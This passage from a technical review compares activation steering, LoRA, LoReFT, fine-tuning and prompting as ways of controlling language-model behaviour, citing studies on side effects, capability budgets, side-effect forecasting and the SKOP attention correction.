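LoReFT trains small edits to the hidden states and leaves the weights frozen, so its comparison with LoRA is the most useful one for assessing DiffLM's argument. On this model, both methods used the same examples, layers, rank and number of passes. LoReFT increased expression of the concept more than LoRA did, but it also reduced relevance more. The same was true on the larger model, where concept expression rose by 1.225 with LoReFT and 0.819 with LoRA, while relevance fell by 0.389 and 0.187. Freezing the weights gave no clear advantage while the module was on.

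SFT did worse than LoReFT on all three measures, but its figures come from 13 concepts and the others from 50. LoRA and SFT also trained repeatedly on only 72 positive examples per concept, with 24 passes for LoRA and 8 for SFT. Repetition seemed to matter a lot for forgetting, so fewer passes might have preserved more of the model's general capability.

Some of the lost relevance comes from imitating DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek was instructed to write answers related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so a method that imitates those answers well will learn to go off topic.

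The prompt's good result also depended on having DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model than Gemma, write a separate prompt for each concept. LoRA did beat the fixed one-sentence prompt, however, expressing more of the concept with the same loss of relevance.

Steering looked better in an earlier test. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a network that turns a written request into a steering vector. It scored answers by the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, which is zero if any of the three is zero. On the larger Gemma, the method scored 1.091, compared with 1.075 for prompting, 0.777 for LoReFT and 0.602 for LoRA. The score doesn't cover knowledge, mathematics or safety. In SteerScope, the same method again expressed the concept more than the prompt did on the larger model, but its relevance fell by 0.442 points, compared with 0.038 for the prompt.

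### Strength, data and language

SteerScope's single strength for LoRA and SFT leaves open whether they would show the same trade-off as steering. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, filled part of this gap by giving all three kinds of control an adjustable strength $m$. If a layer computes $Wh + b$ from a hidden state $h$, the controlled layer computes

$$(W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$$

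A steering vector changes only $b$, LoRA changes only $W$, and fine-tuning the layer can change both.

Xu and colleagues then compared two prepared answers to each question, one with the target concept and one with its opposite. Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 3% and 1%, and stronger control changes these to 0.9% and 0.1%. The preference for the concept has risen from 3:1 to 9:1, but the total probability of a suitable answer, which the researchers call the model's utility, has fallen from 4% to 1%.

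All three kinds of control produced similarly shaped curves. Preference rose steadily at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as control got stronger in either direction. The researchers suggest that strong control pushes hidden states outside the range that later layers can process reliably. The evidence on lost ability is indirect, because a model that gave an equally good answer in different words would also lose utility by this measure. The fine-tuning also changed only one kind of matrix, but the results give no sign that changing weights is inherently worse than adding vectors.

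In SteerScope, some steering vectors applied at low strength raised the smaller model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the particular direction and not just on slightly disturbing the model.

How a method gets its vector seems to matter more than whether the weights are frozen. Averaged differences between hidden states, the basis of Stolfo and colleagues' instruction vectors, had worse trade-offs than trained modules. They kept a larger share of their effect when data were scarce, but that effect was already small. With 24 examples per concept, the averaged difference raised the larger model's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.21, compared with 0.09 for LoRA and 0.91 for the varying-strength vectors. Those vectors also use DeepSeek's written prompts, which provide information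 that LoRA lacks. The prompt alone raised the score by 1.06 without any examples.

Yang and colleagues also tested the modules trained on the English examples with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually still appeared, but for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect on the smaller model, responses lost more relevance than in English. The better prompt kept about 100% of its combined gain, LoRA 92%, LoReFT 79%, SFT 68% and the averaged difference 46%. On the larger model, the averaged difference kept 88%, so poor transfer may partly reflect the limits of a small model.

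### How far this applies to structure

SteerScope's targets are mostly subjects and themes, with some concepts from code and mathematics. None of its tests requires a particular schema, so the sizes of its losses probably don't carry over to controlling structure. The losses could be smaller for structure, because a numbered list can hold any topic, while an unrelated theme takes space in the answer away from the user's topic. They could also be larger, because one misplaced brace may make a JSON record unusable, while a slightly awkward sentence can still be used.

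The link between steering strength and side effects is more likely to carry over to layout. A vector that pushes hidden states too far can disrupt later layers whether it represents a theme or a layout, and some of Stolfo and colleagues' format vectors did this. Their results are also consistent with the advantage of prompting. But a short prompt about a theme is easier for a model to follow than a schema of several thousand tokens, and a trained module might help more with the schema.

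We can't confidently extend the ranking of LoRA, SFT and steering to memory injection, embedding injection, RLHF or the kind of soft prompts DiffLM uses, because SteerScope includes none of them. For soft prompts, the closest evidence is the Qwen3-8B experiment described with DiffLM, in which an ordinary soft prompt did slightly more damage than LoRA.

### Choosing a strength within a budget

An operator could instead set a limit on capability loss and look for the strongest steering within it. Raj (2026) tested this in *How Far Can You Steer?* using contrastive activation addition (CAA), the steering-vector method from the comparisons in *Memory Inception*. Raj steered seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, up and down in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gave 56 cases.

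For each case, Raj first picked the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour. Next came three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. A strength $\alpha$ was acceptable under a budget $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\min_k\ \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ and $\mathrm{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. Raj chose the acceptable strength with the largest effect, fixed it, and repeated the tests on new questions. A setting survived if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on all three benchmarks.

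| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering, out of 56 | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates exclude cases in which the best choice was not to steer. Under the 1-point budget there were 32 of these, so usable steering survived in only 9 of 56 cases (16%). The steered settings that failed did so mostly because they lost too much capability, since 23 of the 24 steered settings still changed the behaviour.

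A harmless vector could fail the strict budget by chance, as Raj acknowledges. For example, if steering changed whether 4% of the answers to 1,500 questions were right, with as many improving as getting worse, the margin of error would be about one point.

Steering also caused damage that the benchmarks didn't detect. With the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, though that test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63%, slightly more than the largest rise that Li, Lu and Liu measured for Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training. Stronger steering raised it further. The comparison is rough because the models and targets differ, but a carefully limited steering vector can evidently worsen a model's predictions of ordinary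 text about as much as careful LoRA training does, while the vector is on.

Multiple-choice results also did not reliably predict how steering affected written answers. Steering changed flattery in the intended direction in both settings. For hallucination, steering to increase it and steering to decrease it both raised the average score for written answers, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some Llama 3.1 answers never ended. An operator who wants steps or records would therefore need to test complete outputs.

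### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Testing every ability for every vector takes a lot of computation, so Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to predict the side effects before steering. They first measured these effects in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they steered the roughly 50 behaviours that responded reliably and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours, which took about 128,000 answers per model.

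Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering that increased initiative also tended to deepen explanations and make answers less concise. Answer length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. Vectors for length, detail or worked steps probably lie along this trade-off, so they may change much more of an answer than its layout.

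The similarity between two steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting whether they will affect each other's behaviours, explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

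Ong and colleagues forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^{\top} W v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$, $W$ is a matrix that predicts how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later, and $r_j$ is a direction that detects behaviour $j$ there. Both $W$ and $r_j$ were learned from at most about 2,000 ordinary, unsteered answers. The forecast effect of steering $i$ on $j$ can differ from that of steering $j$ on $i$, because the formula uses $v$ for the steered behaviour and $r$ for the detected one.

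Among the 10% of side effects that the formula ranked largest, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted size less well. Its ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.27 to 0.39, while measurements repeated with other prompts correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. The formula is accurate enough to help an operator decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests. The scores also come from a model, and blind human ratings reproduced that model's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

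### Keeping attention on the right tokens

Luo and colleagues traced much of the damage in their experiments to attention. Adding a vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$ to a query changes the difference between the attention scores of tokens $j$ and $j'$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r^{\top}(k_j - k_{j'})$$

where $k_j$ and $k_{j'}$ are the tokens' keys and $d$ is their length. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens usually received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less useful ones. In one mathematics problem, the steered model complained that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

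Removing every part of $r$ that shifts attention also removed most of the steering effect. The SKOP method instead removes only the parts that most strongly move attention from the important tokens to the rest. It finds these directions by comparing the keys of the two groups of tokens on sample tasks. If $r$ were $(3, 4)$ and the harmful direction were the second axis, SKOP would leave $(3, 0)$. It applies this correction to the 20% of attention heads most at risk and leaves the vectors in the others unchanged.

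The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A model graded power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4, and the other columns give percentages averaged over four steering targets. IFBench is a test similar to IFEval.

| Method | Power-seeking | IFBench | Science questions | Common sense | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| LoRA | 2.31 | 16.8 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 29.0 |
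| Ordinary query steering | 2.55 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and avoided most of the damage. Ordinary steering at a lower strength would also have reduced the damage, but SKOP preserved more ability at every strength the researchers tried. They took SKOP's sample tasks from benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following, the same kinds of ability they then tested. Samples from a single subject worked about as well, which is reassuring, but Raj's results are a good reason to check other abilities too.

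Another approach limits the change in the output distribution directly. The method in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* optimises vectors for each prompt to increase reward, with a penalty that approximates KL divergence. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the measured divergence from 162.2 to 47.5, while the reward for the best answers rose slightly, from 9.31 to 9.60. KL divergence predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, so a smaller value is encouraging, but nobody has tested these steered models on general benchmarks.

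Luo and colleagues also tested one format instruction, which was to wrap the whole answer in double quotation marks. They made a vector from the instruction and applied it while Llama searched a long text for a stated fact. The table gives the percentage of answers in the right format and the percentage of facts Llama found.

| Length of text in tokens | Format, ordinary steering | Format, SKOP | Facts found, no steering | Facts found, ordinary steering | Facts found, SKOP |
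|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.5 | 84.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 4,000 | 65.5 | 79.8 | 99.8 | 89.1 | 95.0 |
| 16,000 | 36.4 | 71.6 | 97.8 | 72.6 | 88.2 |

With short texts, imposing the format barely reduced performance. With long ones, the model lost both the format and the facts under ordinary steering, and even with SKOP it missed about one fact in eight. A vector tested only on short prompts could therefore fail on a longer input, such as a long medical file. The experiment covers one model and one very simple format, and the reported results don't compare steering with a written instruction or a fine-tuned model.
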